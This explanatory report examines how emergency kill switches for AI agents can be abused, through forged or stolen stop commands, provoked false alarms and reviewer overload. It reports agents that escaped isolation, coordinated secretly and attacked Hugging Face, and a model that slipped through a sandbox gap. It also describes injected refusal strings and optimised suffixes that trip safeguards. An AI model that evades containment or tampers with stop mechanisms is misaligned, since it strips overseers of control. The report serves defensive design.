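# Emergency shutdown of AI agents as a means of attack, and the authorisation and rate limits proposed against it

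## Emergency stops for AI agents and the two ways they fail

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it do more than return text, such as call tools, send payments or change records. A kill switch is any mechanism meant to stop an agent or remove its power to act, whether it affects a single task or every agent a company runs. Operators want one because a faulty agent can do damage faster than a person can follow. But an attacker who can trigger the switch can also use it to stop agents that are working properly. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to those who rely on it.

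Current interest in kill switches dates from July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A Senate bill followed in September. The UK's AI minister expects a pending cyber-security bill to include some AI protections, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Companies including Salesforce and Nvidia now offer products that halt or quarantine agents.

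### Where a stop can act

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines what the agent can do. The two work in a loop. The harness sends the model the current state of the task, and the model returns a next step. The harness then carries out that step, using a credential, a network and a machine, and sends the result back to the model. An operator can break this loop in several places, and what remains active afterwards depends on where they break it.

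The obvious place to stop an agent is the running process, where an operator ends the harness program and the loop stops. This is quick, but it doesn't cancel everything the agent has already set up. A login that the agent opened stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it, and a payment already in a queue still goes out. Other agents also keep running, which mattered in July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ending even fifty processes would not have stopped the attack.

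On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post with interim advice on managing the cyber risk of agentic AI, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. Besides stopping the AI process, organisations may also need controls that rapidly restrict network access and cut communication between the agents and the model infrastructure behind them, according to Turner's report of the advice in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Neither Turner nor Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, mentions any advice on preventing unauthorised use of the shutdown.

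An agent can be stopped at the model service by cutting its link to the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a working system of this kind for the company's own research workloads. Each job registers and receives an identifier. Before the inference engine (the software that runs the model) generates anything, it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and it refuses if somebody has stopped the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process itself may keep running, but it gets no more model output, so the stop doesn't depend on the workload responding to a command. OpenAI says a job loses its ability to progress at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the stop order. The delay exists because the engines cache permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and a cached permission remains usable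 for a short time after the order. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the system's performance under different conditions.

A company that rents its model from someone else can't do this, but it usually controls the agent's credentials. These include API keys (which programs use to identify themselves to one another), permissions that a user has delegated, and sessions already logged in. The NCSC counts all of them towards an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. Once an operator revokes them, the agent can still propose payments, but the accounts system will reject them. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If several agents share one service account, revoking it stops them all. The NCSC also recommends giving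 each agent a separate identity, which Heaton says lets staff switch off the one that misbehaved without guessing.

In October 2026 three US agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the monitoring layers listed in these practices leave out identity and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it seems right for firms that only deploy agents.

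An operator can also stop an agent by cutting off its tools or its network access. Every tool call can be routed through a gateway, a server that inspects each call and can refuse it. For networks, the NCSC sets out four levels of restriction, which Heaton lists: unrestricted internet access, an approved list of destinations, a connection only to the model's own service, and no external access, with the model running inside the sandbox (the closed environment that contains the agent). At the third level, cutting one connection is enough to halt the agent. At the fourth, the agent is well contained, but no outside model provider can stop it, because the model is inside the sandbox too.

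The remaining option is to shut down the hardware. Companies can turn off servers, though Axios notes that the strongest systems run across many machines and can't be switched off at a single point. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating license", so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

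### The stop path

The stop path is the chain of steps from the first sign of trouble to the return to normal work: alarm, decision, authorisation, transmission, execution and restart. An ordinary hypothetical case is a manufacturer whose agent checks supplier invoices against orders and approves them for payment.

One morning the monitoring software raises an alarm because the agent has approved eleven invoices within an hour from suppliers whose bank details changed overnight. This might be fraud, or the suppliers might be related firms that have moved to a new bank.

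An analyst on duty now has to decide whether to stop the agent, and the default matters a great deal if she can't. OpenAI's own staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. If the default were to continue, the agent would keep paying while the analyst telephoned suppliers.

Somebody or something must then verify that the analyst is authorised to give the order. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the emergency stop. In the payments case, the manufacturer owns the bank account, a vendor may supply the harness and a third firm may run the model. Each could stop the agent in a different way.

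The order then goes from the analyst's console to the system that enforces it, in this case the identity system that issues the agent's credentials. It can get lost or arrive late, and an impostor can send a forged order.

When the stop is executed, the identity system revokes the agent's credential and the agent approves nothing further. Payments that have already reached the bank still go out unless someone recalls them. The rest should end up in a safe state, which is the condition the designers chose because it does the least harm. For invoices, that is probably a queue of unpaid invoices that clerks can work through by hand, with a record of the items the agent had half finished.

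Before a restart, someone has to conclude that the danger has passed, issue new credentials and reconcile the half-finished items so that no supplier gets paid twice. After the restart, there is a backlog to clear. If the alarm was false, most of the harm comes from this recovery process.

In September 2026, a real shutdown process at OpenAI failed between the alert and the order to stop. A research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. The monitor caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room's 35-second response time would not by itself have prevented this delay, because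 it is measured from when the order to stop arrives, and in September that order was missing.

OpenAI has also worked on that link. The model that monitors a training run can now send Control Room a stop order itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This removes the step that took the two and a half hours, but also the person who might have recognised a false alarm.

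### False activation and failure on demand

A false activation is a shutdown that no legitimate authority wanted or no real danger justified. A failure on demand is a needed shutdown that happens too late or not at all. OpenAI's September run was a failure on demand. If the manufacturer's suppliers really had just changed banks, stopping the payments agent would be a false activation.

For any given monitor, reducing false activations tends to increase missed dangers, and vice versa. Suppose the monitor gives each session a danger score *s* and orders a stop when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. The chance of a false activation is then P(*s* ≥ *t*) for a harmless session, and the chance of missing a real danger is P(*s* < *t*) for a dangerous one. Lowering *t* raises the chance of a false activation and reduces the chance of a miss, or leaves either unchanged.

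In an invented example, an agent runs 10,000 sessions a year, 10 of them dangerous. With a high threshold, the monitor catches 5 of the 10 and needlessly stops 0.1% of the harmless sessions, or about 10. With a low threshold, it catches 9 and needlessly stops 2%, or about 200. The low threshold therefore catches four more dangerous sessions but adds about 190 needless stops, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous session does more than about 47 times as much harm as a needless stop. The low threshold looks sensible for a research run, which loses a few hours when it halts, but the choice is much less clear for a payments agent at the end of the quarter.

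The same trade-off applies to the rest of the path. A stop works only if all five links work: alarm, decision, authorisation, transmission and execution. If each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path works about 95% of the time. Requiring an extra approval keeps impostors out, but it also adds a link that can fail, for example if the approver can't be reached at night. Rules that favour stopping, such as OpenAI's 30-minute default, make needed stops less likely to fail but unwarranted stops more likely.

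A better monitor can lower both error rates at once, so reducing one does not have to raise the other. Current monitors have plenty of room to improve. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each, and Axios reports that half of the attacks were never caught and only 8 were caught every time. The other 12 were evidently caught in some trials and missed in others. These figures cover only missed dangers. There is less evidence about false alerts, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how many of them have led Control Room to stop a job.

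Another way to ease the tension is to make false activations less disruptive. For some long-running sessions, OpenAI uses a monitor that pauses the work and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the monitor was wrong. A mistaken pause delays the work by minutes, which matters less in a coding session than in a stream of payments with deadlines. The user must also be available to respond.

These calculations apply only when mistakes are accidental. An attacker who finds one kind of invoice that reliably trips the alarm can send it every day, and the company then can't use a false-activation rate of 0.1% to predict how often its agent will stop.

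### Triggering the switch and blocking it

People who worry about attacks on kill switches may mean either of two opposite attacks. In the first, called a false activation, an attacker uses the switch to deny service. An extortionist might stop a manufacturer's payments agent on the last day of the quarter and demand money to leave it alone. In the second, called a failure on demand, an attacker blocks the switch so that a dangerous agent keeps running. A fraudster who has already taken control of an agent might jam the channel that carries the stop order, because he makes money every hour the agent keeps running.

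In the second case, the agent itself may be the attacker. The NCSC warned that agents could discover and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and IT Brew asked why an agent able to escape its bounds could not also turn off a kill switch. This is the argument for putting the stop outside the agent's reach, in the model service or identity system, where it does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

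A defence against one attack can make the other easier. The clearest example is what a system does when its stop service stops responding. If Control Room fails or an attacker interferes with it, every model request is refused until it recovers, according to The Insider, which adds that the rule already applied to frontier-model research and would reach the remaining research within days. An attacker who disables Control Room therefore cannot keep a dangerous model running, but he does cause an outage across the research infrastructure. If he wants an outage, the stop service is his best target. If agents instead carried on when the stop service failed, disabling it would not help an extortionist who threatens an outage, but it would let a fraudster keep his agents running. The blocking design is surely better for a research laboratory, which can tolerate a day without experiments, but the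 choice is harder for a hospital or a payments network.

### Stopping many agents at once

Mass de-autonomisation means stopping many agents, or removing their permission to act, at about the same time. The phrase is a descriptive label that neither Axios nor IT Brew uses in writing about kill switches, though both describe its elements. MuleSoft's product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. A command's scope is everything it reaches. At the widest scope, one mistaken or forged command stops every agent in the company, as the extortionist stopped one. IT Brew warns that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

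Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, doubts that anyone could build a universal switch. He told IT Brew that it would be like trying to shut down the internet globally, given how many models and agents are in use. He is probably right, which limits the worst case. But an attacker could stop a great many agents with a switch that covers a shared identity system or a widely used model service, and companies already have their own reasons to build such switches.

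## Forged stop commands and stolen authority

An attacker can turn a company's kill switch against its own agents in two direct ways. One is to forge the stop order, which works if the system that receives it doesn't check who sent it. The other is to take over the account of someone entitled to give the order, so that it comes from an authorised account even though nobody at the company wanted it. The examples below come from railways, cranes and office computers, and none involved an AI agent. The reasoning still applies fairly well to agents, because it depends very little on what kind of machine is being stopped.

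### Why a useful stop is useful to an attacker

The argument has three premises:

1. A useful stop overrides normal operation. If an agent could refuse the order, or finish its task first, the switch would fail in the emergencies it is meant for.
2. Whoever can get a stop order accepted can deny service. The system halts because the order is valid, whatever the sender's reason for giving it.
3. An order has the same scope whoever sends it.

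An attacker who gains control of a shutdown switch can stop everything the switch can stop. If the broadest stop command a company can issue halts one session, the attacker can halt only one session at a time.

The second premise is the easiest to question, because a system could ignore any order that came without evidence of danger. But then somebody would have to judge the evidence while the agent was still doing damage, and an attacker can fabricate evidence too. Designers have more control over the third premise, since they decide how much a single order covers. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* explains that the software companies use to administer their laptops and phones is a valuable target, because central control over many devices lets an intruder act quickly and on a large scale. A console that governs a company's agents would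 be attractive to attackers for the same reason.

The size of the risk depends on how hard a stop command is to forge or steal, and on how well people can manage while the agents are down.

### Could the attacker do worse anyway?

An intruder with enough access to issue a stop command may have better options. For example, one who controls the manufacturer's payment systems could pay himself instead of stopping the payments. If this is generally true, the kill switch adds little to the danger, and the company should concentrate on keeping intruders out.

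The objection holds only if everyone who could get a stop order accepted could also do worse damage with the same access.

Designers often make *S* larger than *W* on purpose. A stop has to work quickly and be available to whoever notices the danger, who may be the most junior person on the shift. Organisations therefore have good reason to require less authorisation for stopping a machine than for starting or reprogramming it. At the manufacturer, the analyst on duty might have permission to suspend the payments agent but not to approve a payment or change a supplier's bank details. A thief with her password could halt the payments and do little else. OpenAI's Control Room widens the group further by accepting stop orders from a monitoring model as well as from people.

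An attacker who could do worse may still prefer to stop the payments agent, because he needs to know almost nothing to do it. The company has already built the stop mechanism and made sure that it works. To commit fraud through the agent, he would have to learn which suppliers the company pays and what amounts would pass unnoticed. An extortionist or a hostile state may also want an outage more than money.

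### The Polish trains of August 2023

A "radio-stop" signal applies the emergency brakes of any Polish train that receives it. The signal had no authentication, meaning no check on who had sent it. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that apparently anyone with a simple walkie-talkie could disrupt the national rail system.

Late on Friday 25 August, somebody sent false stop signals to trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. On Sunday, false signals twice stopped traffic on a line near Białystok, on the other side of the country. Over the weekend, the signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, by Radio Poland's count. Trains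 were stopped again on Tuesday. A spokesman for PKP PLK, which runs the rail network, said that 25 passenger trains in four regions had stopped by early afternoon, with an average delay of seven minutes and no danger to passengers, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

The 25 trains delayed on Tuesday lost an average of only about seven minutes each. Their combined delay was about three hours, roughly as long as the single interruption near Szczecin. The harm from a forged stop evidently depends heavily on how fast the operator can establish that the alarm is false and resume operations.

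The trains are also the clearest counterexample to the claim that an attacker could do worse anyway. The signal can only trigger the brakes of trains within range, according to a comment in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. It cannot derail a train, change its route or alter the trackside signals. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reported that PKP PLK, the operator, also stressed that radio-stop was not part of rail traffic control. The operator meant this as reassurance, but it also means that people with no power to do anything worse to the railway could still stop trains.

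According to the same comment in Industrial Cyber, radio-stop was already being misused several hundred times in a usual year, which the authorities had long treated as hooliganism. A railway can probably tolerate that. A false stop typically causes a delay of minutes, while a missed one could kill people, so it makes sense to let almost anybody stop a train despite the pranks. This trade-off gets worse when someone sends the signals deliberately and repeatedly, as happened that August.

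The range of a radio also limits the damage. Somebody had to transmit near both Szczecin and Białystok to stop trains in both areas. An order to stop AI agents would normally travel over the internet, where distance does not limit its reach.

Industrial Cyber noted that network security staff could not have seen the attack, because the signal went over the air directly to the locomotive. A separate channel for stopping AI agents could have a similar problem. It is harder for a misbehaving agent to block, but the people who monitor the company's ordinary network may not be watching it.

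The response came mainly from the police and prosecutors. On the Sunday, police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving officer, and prosecutors charged them. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that the regional police commander suspended the officer and began proceedings to dismiss him. The Internal Security Agency also took up the case. But the 25 trains were stopped two days after the arrests, and catching one sender does not prevent the next from using the same signal. A technical remedy would have to let trains distinguish genuine signals from false ones, which means changing equipment in the locomotives and wherever staff send the signal from. That is slow and expensive on a national railway, but building such a check into software that nobody has deployed yet should be much cheaper.

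### Cranes and other machines with remote controls

Industrial radio remote controls had similar weaknesses. Operators use them to drive cranes and hoists from a distance, and most people would expect the emergency stop to be their safest function. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), researchers at the security company Trend Micro, studied these devices in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*. They grouped the attacks into five classes:

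- replay, in which an attacker sends a recorded genuine command again;
- command injection, in which he sends commands of his own;
- abuse of the emergency stop;
- malicious re-pairing, which interferes with the link between a machine and its proper controller;
- malicious reprogramming of the controller, possibly from afar through the computer used to set it up.

Trend Micro's *Demonstrating Command Injection and E-Stop Abuse Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* describes how an attacker could abuse the emergency stop to cause a persistent denial of service. The Polish trains could move off again after each false signal, but a crane under continuous attack stays out of use until somebody finds the transmitter or replaces the controls.

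According to Trend Micro, the researchers could also switch a machine on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. The same weak protocols therefore let an attacker both trigger a false emergency stop and override a real one. A reliable check on the sender would help with both problems by rejecting the attacker's stop and start commands.

The objection that an attacker could do worse is correct for these machines. Someone able to forge a stop command could often forge a movement command too, and an unexpected crane movement can kill someone, so a site manager would be right to worry about that first.

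Trend Micro blames proprietary radio protocols, some of them decades old, whose designers planned for accidents but paid little attention to people who would send false commands on purpose. The company sells security products and so has an interest in finding such flaws, but it demonstrated them on full-sized machines and notified the manufacturers. The study shows that the attacks work, but not how often anyone carries them out.

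### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers used the remote-erase function of Microsoft Intune against Stryker, a medical technology company based in Michigan. Stryker managed its employees' devices with Intune, which lets administrators configure laptops and phones from one place and erase them remotely, for example after a theft. Stronger authentication of commands would not have helped the company.

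The most detailed description of how they did it comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays the source's claim that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which has far wider powers. From there they ordered the wipes. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that researchers at the security company Halcyon said an attacker would need one of these two kinds of privilege to order the wipes, so the claim is at least plausible.

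Accounts differ on how many devices were wiped. A group calling itself Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source said almost 80,000 were erased within hours, and Cybersecurity Dive reported only "thousands". Handala had reason to exaggerate. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used the Handala website to claim credit for the attack as part of its psychological operations. The group also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no evidence of that, according to TechRadar. BleepingComputer's figure therefore seems more credible than Handala's, though it rests on a single anonymous source.

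Stryker at first said that it had found no malware. On 23 March it corrected this in its *Customer Updates* (2026), saying that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, but that the file could not spread. If the reported account is right, the file did not need to spread, because Intune was already connected to every device it managed and delivered the wipe orders as it would any others.

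The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Sales representatives took orders by hand where they could, and hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed implants made for individual patients. Stryker said its medical products were unaffected and safe to use.

Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator in May, gives some idea of the cost. Some employees could not get into the company's systems, and staff fell back on manual processes, which the company warned are less efficient and more prone to error. Gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods, fell to 63.3%, from 63.8% in the same quarter a year earlier. That half-point fall understates the damage, because higher manufacturing and supply-chain costs took two percentage points off the margin and other changes, mostly lower special charges,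 offset most of that. Two points of the quarter's $6.02 billion in sales is about $120 million. Stryker attributed the higher costs primarily to production standing idle because of the incident, so the attack probably accounts for most, but not all, of that sum.

The interruption lasted longer than the wiping. Production stopped for almost three weeks, according to MarketBeat's *Stryker Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, whereas the filing says that manufacturing resumed "shortly after" the attack. Both may be true, since Stryker restarted its plants one after another. The company gave no total for lost sales, as MedTech Dive noted. Much of the business seems to have been delayed rather than lost. Second-quarter net sales rose 9.4% from a year earlier, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Stryker’s net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*, and the chief executive linked the result to the recovery.

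The remote wipe at Stryker is a precedent for the abuse of AI kill switches, although a remote wipe is not itself a kill switch. It erases the device, which must be set up again before anyone can work on it. A well-designed agent shutdown leaves the agent's records intact, so staff can issue new credentials and carry on. The disruption per device at Stryker is therefore a poor guide to the disruption per agent. The route of the attack is a much better guide to how agents could be attacked, because an agent console may work in the same way: an administrator signs in and gives an order, and the system carries it out on everything in its scope.

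The objection that attackers have worse options is strong here, because a Global Administrator can do much besides wiping devices, and the attackers could presumably have done serious harm without the wipe command. But the command gave them a working way to reach tens of thousands of devices in a few hours, and without it they would have had to find another.

### What authentication can and cannot stop

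Authentication that a stranger with a radio could not forge would have kept the false signals in Poland from stopping trains. It would also have to reject recordings of genuine signals, or an attacker could record one during a real emergency and replay it later.

Checking the origin of each command would not have stopped the wipes at Stryker, because they reportedly came from an administrator's account. Such a check establishes which account or key issued an order, but not who is using it or whether the company wants the order carried out. An administrator acting out of spite or under threat would also pass the check.

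In its alert after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber-security agency, recommended sign-in methods that resist phishing, which make accounts harder to steal. It also recommended that a second administrator approve actions such as wiping devices. This approval offers some protection even after an attacker has got into an account.

In the manufacturer's case, a forger would send the identity system a message made to look like it came from the analyst's console. If the system checked properly, it would discard the message and the payments agent would keep working. A thief would instead log in as the analyst and press the button she uses. The identity system would revoke the agent's credential, as it should, and the log would show the analyst's name.

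The two attacks also call for different recoveries. After a forged order, staff can compare the agents' records with the console's and see that nobody sent it from the console. They can then restart the agents, although the forger can stop them again until someone adds the missing check. After a theft, the records agree, so the company first has to work out that its administrator did not give the order. It also has to remove the intruder before restarting anything, because he may still be able to stop the agents again or lock out the people restoring them. According to Stryker's update of 23 March, its staff had to regain access to their own systems as well as remove the intruders.

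## False alarms that make a system stop itself

An attacker who can trigger the company's own monitor doesn't have to forge a stop order or steal an account. A provoked shutdown is a false activation that somebody causes by creating signs of danger that set off a genuine detector or safeguard. At the manufacturer, an attacker could register a few small suppliers, submit invoices from all of them and change their bank details overnight. This would raise the same alarm as before, and the monitor would suspend the payments agent if it had the power to.

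Signing the stop commands cryptographically would not help here, just as it would not have helped at Stryker. The monitor itself issued the order, with the right key and for a reason its designers approved. The identity system can therefore verify the signature correctly and still revoke the credential of an agent that was working properly.

Account lockout is the simplest case. Suppose a login system locks an account after five wrong passwords to stop people guessing passwords. Anyone who knows a colleague's user name can then lock her out by typing five wrong passwords. The designers could make the lock expire after 15 minutes, so that an attacker would have to do this four times an hour to keep her out. But someone trying to guess the password would then get up to 480 guesses a day, instead of the five in total that a permanent lock allows.

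### Security software that disables its own users

Microsoft's Defender XDR security software has a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from a company's devices, accounts and e-mail, and when these indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, the feature can disable accounts or isolate machines without waiting for staff. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the security training provider SANS Institute, examined whether an attacker could turn this feature against the company using it.

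CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test in which Enriquez built a network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working by hand from several of their accounts. Once Defender's confidence passed its threshold, it disabled all 18 accounts, including that of the domain administrator, who would normally re-enable the others. Nobody could then get into the domain.

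This was one small laboratory network, so it can't show how a company with thousands of accounts and carefully chosen settings would fare. The simulated intruder also controlled several accounts already, and someone in that position can usually do other damage, though they may still want the shutdown. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can use badly configured tools of this kind to disrupt administrators' accounts, which delays the response to whatever else the attackers are doing.

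Defender's detector was arguably right in this test, since the activity was meant to look like an intrusion and did. The problem was the size of the response, which a more accurate detector would not have reduced. Enriquez similarly argues that autonomous tools act on thresholds and "do not consistently account for system-level impact". He calls for governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and system-wide constraints.

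He also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that their own software was doing this, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an intrusion and called in the security leadership. No attacker had planned the confusion, but a provoked shutdown would probably confuse staff in the same way, and they would lose time hunting for an intruder in the wrong place.

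### Text that stops a model

AI agents add a new way to trigger a safeguard because they read so much text written by strangers. Until this year, an attacker could make Anthropic's Claude models stop by pasting in one line. Anthropic had documented a fixed string that made the models refuse to continue, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal without writing a prompt that broke the rules. The string worked wherever it appeared in the model's input. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

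Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of an automated assessment of documents or source code. If the person who wrote the material hides a reserved string in a comment or footer, the model call can end before any check is made, and the record can look like a normal completion. The attacker has then both denied service and escaped scrutiny. Olejnik advises developers to treat such a stop as an incomplete assessment, to filter out reserved strings before the model receives the text, and to process items separately so that one refusal can't suppress a whole batch, such as a morning's invoices at the manufacturer.

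People have reportedly used the string in practice. Frichette refers to a case involving malware, and *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the blog of a Claude-based agent called Tom, describes another case more fully. According to the post, a Wikipedia user pasted the string on the agent's talk page, remarking that it was time to "test the claude killswitch", and every scheduled session that fetched the page then stopped. The story is uncorroborated, but the mechanism matches Frichette's description.

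By that account, it took twelve hours to find the cause. The sessions ended without an error message, and the logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested the agent was doing something wrong. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the string was still in the saved history. Frichette explains that software that stores and replays a conversation will keep triggering refusals until someone removes the offending text.

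A filter can catch a fixed string but is less useful against text that an attacker composes to look dangerous to one particular safeguard. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well such text works. Their main target was Llama Guard, a series of models that classify requests to a language model as safe or unsafe. In their main experiments, the attacker can alter a prompt template, the text that a user's software adds to every request, and wants a short addition that makes the safeguard reject harmless requests.

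To find a phrase that makes a safeguard reject harmless requests, the researchers started from an openly harmful prompt that the safeguard would reject. A program then repeatedly replaced or deleted pieces of the prompt, keeping versions that still triggered a rejection and favouring those that were shorter and less obviously harmful. The result was a nonsense phrase of a few words. Adding a phrase of about 40 characters to the end of each request made Llama Guard 3 reject 98.8% of harmless requests across general questions, programming, mathematics and reading tasks. When such phrases were placed at random positions in the request, it rejected 83.5%.

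Those figures are for an attacker who has a copy of the safeguard and can inspect its internal calculations. When the attacker could only send queries and see the answers, the rate for phrases at the end fell to 85.1% on Llama Guard 3 and 15.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phrases tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests on GPT-4o. All these models are old now, so the numbers don't show the rates for current ones. The attack also worked best on short requests, while an agent's working text is usually long.

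The objection that the attacker could do worse is also partly valid. Someone who can edit the payments agent's template could presumably also change the agent's instructions. A supplier who plants the phrase in an invoice can't change them, but this blocks only requests that contain the invoice, unless the software keeps the text in its history or suspends an agent after repeated rejections.

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against adversarial text, one of which makes random changes to the input. Both reduced the attack's success, but the safeguard lost most of its value. It then caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of the harmless ones when nobody was attacking it.

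### The same text in front of a harmless agent

Some researchers want to stop agents this way on purpose. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built KILLBENCH, a test of whether text on a web page can halt a malicious agent that reads it. A website owner can't shut down a stranger's agent directly, so the site's text may be the only way to stop it. The test gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, and places the stopping text on the second page they visit.

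The researchers compared four kinds of text: a human-written instruction to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters optimised by computer to produce a refusal, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard was hidden text that an automated search had selected because it led models to treat their task as illegitimate.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the same stopping text would halt a harmless agent, using 250 legitimate tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. With no such text on the page, the agent completed 78.66% of the tasks.

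| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted on reading it | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Handwritten instruction | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The handwritten instruction halted about half of the malicious runs and made nearly all of the legitimate ones fail. AutoGuard spared somewhat more legitimate runs, perhaps because it prompts the model to judge its task and a legitimate task can pass that judgement, but the agent still lost almost three quarters of its successes. Some of the failures may not be halts. The optimised string stopped hardly any agents but still lowered the success rate on legitimate tasks by 30 percentage points, so strange text on a page seems to make agents worse at their work even when they carry on.

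The figures come from single runs, and the test on legitimate tasks used one model. Models also differed widely in how often they stopped. GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of cases and Google's Gemma 4 in 8.9%, averaged over the four texts and excluding runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text. The experiment guarantees that the agent reads the text, which a real attacker can't do.

Even so, the results are a problem for anyone running honest agents. The researchers assume that the site's owner places the text, but a customer who can post a review may be able to place it too. An authenticated channel between sites and agents, which they suggest as a long-term replacement, would let an agent ignore instructions from reviewers. It would help less against text that persuades the model its task is wrong, because the effect of that text doesn't depend on who wrote it.

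An operator can also tell its agent to ignore stop notices on web pages. When the researchers gave malicious agents this instruction, AutoGuard's success rate against xAI's Grok 4.3 fell from 71.27% to 31.07%. The same instruction would presumably protect honest agents, but owners of malicious agents can use it just as easily. The researchers conclude that a usable switch would have to respond to the task an agent is doing as well as the page it has read, but they leave open how to build one. For now, they suggest putting stop notices only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk exports, to avoid stopping harmless agents elsewhere on the site.

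### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

When people review alarms before anything stops, an attacker can try to overload the reviewers. OpenAI's response rule, which it adopted after the break-in at Hugging Face, shows how this could work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one). The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging a concern.

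If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a reviewer who is only fairly sure that nothing is wrong is still expected to pause it. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newer Astra model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

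As an invented example, suppose a company with the same rule has six reviewers, who each need ten minutes to clear a false alarm. Together they can clear 18 alarms before the half-hour deadline. If 100 false alarms arrive at once, the other 82 activities stop by default. Clearing all 100 in time would take 34 reviewers. In general, *r* reviewers who need *m* minutes per alarm can clear *rT*/*m* alarms before a deadline of *T* minutes, and the activities with uncleared alarms stop.

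An attacker could trigger 100 alarms with one document if 100 agents read it. This would be difficult against research runs with no route to the internet, but much easier against a company whose agents read e-mail from the public. Reviewers could group alarms that have an obvious common cause and clear them together. They could also rush through all 100, but they would have less than two minutes for each, which would make it easier for someone to slip a real attack past them.

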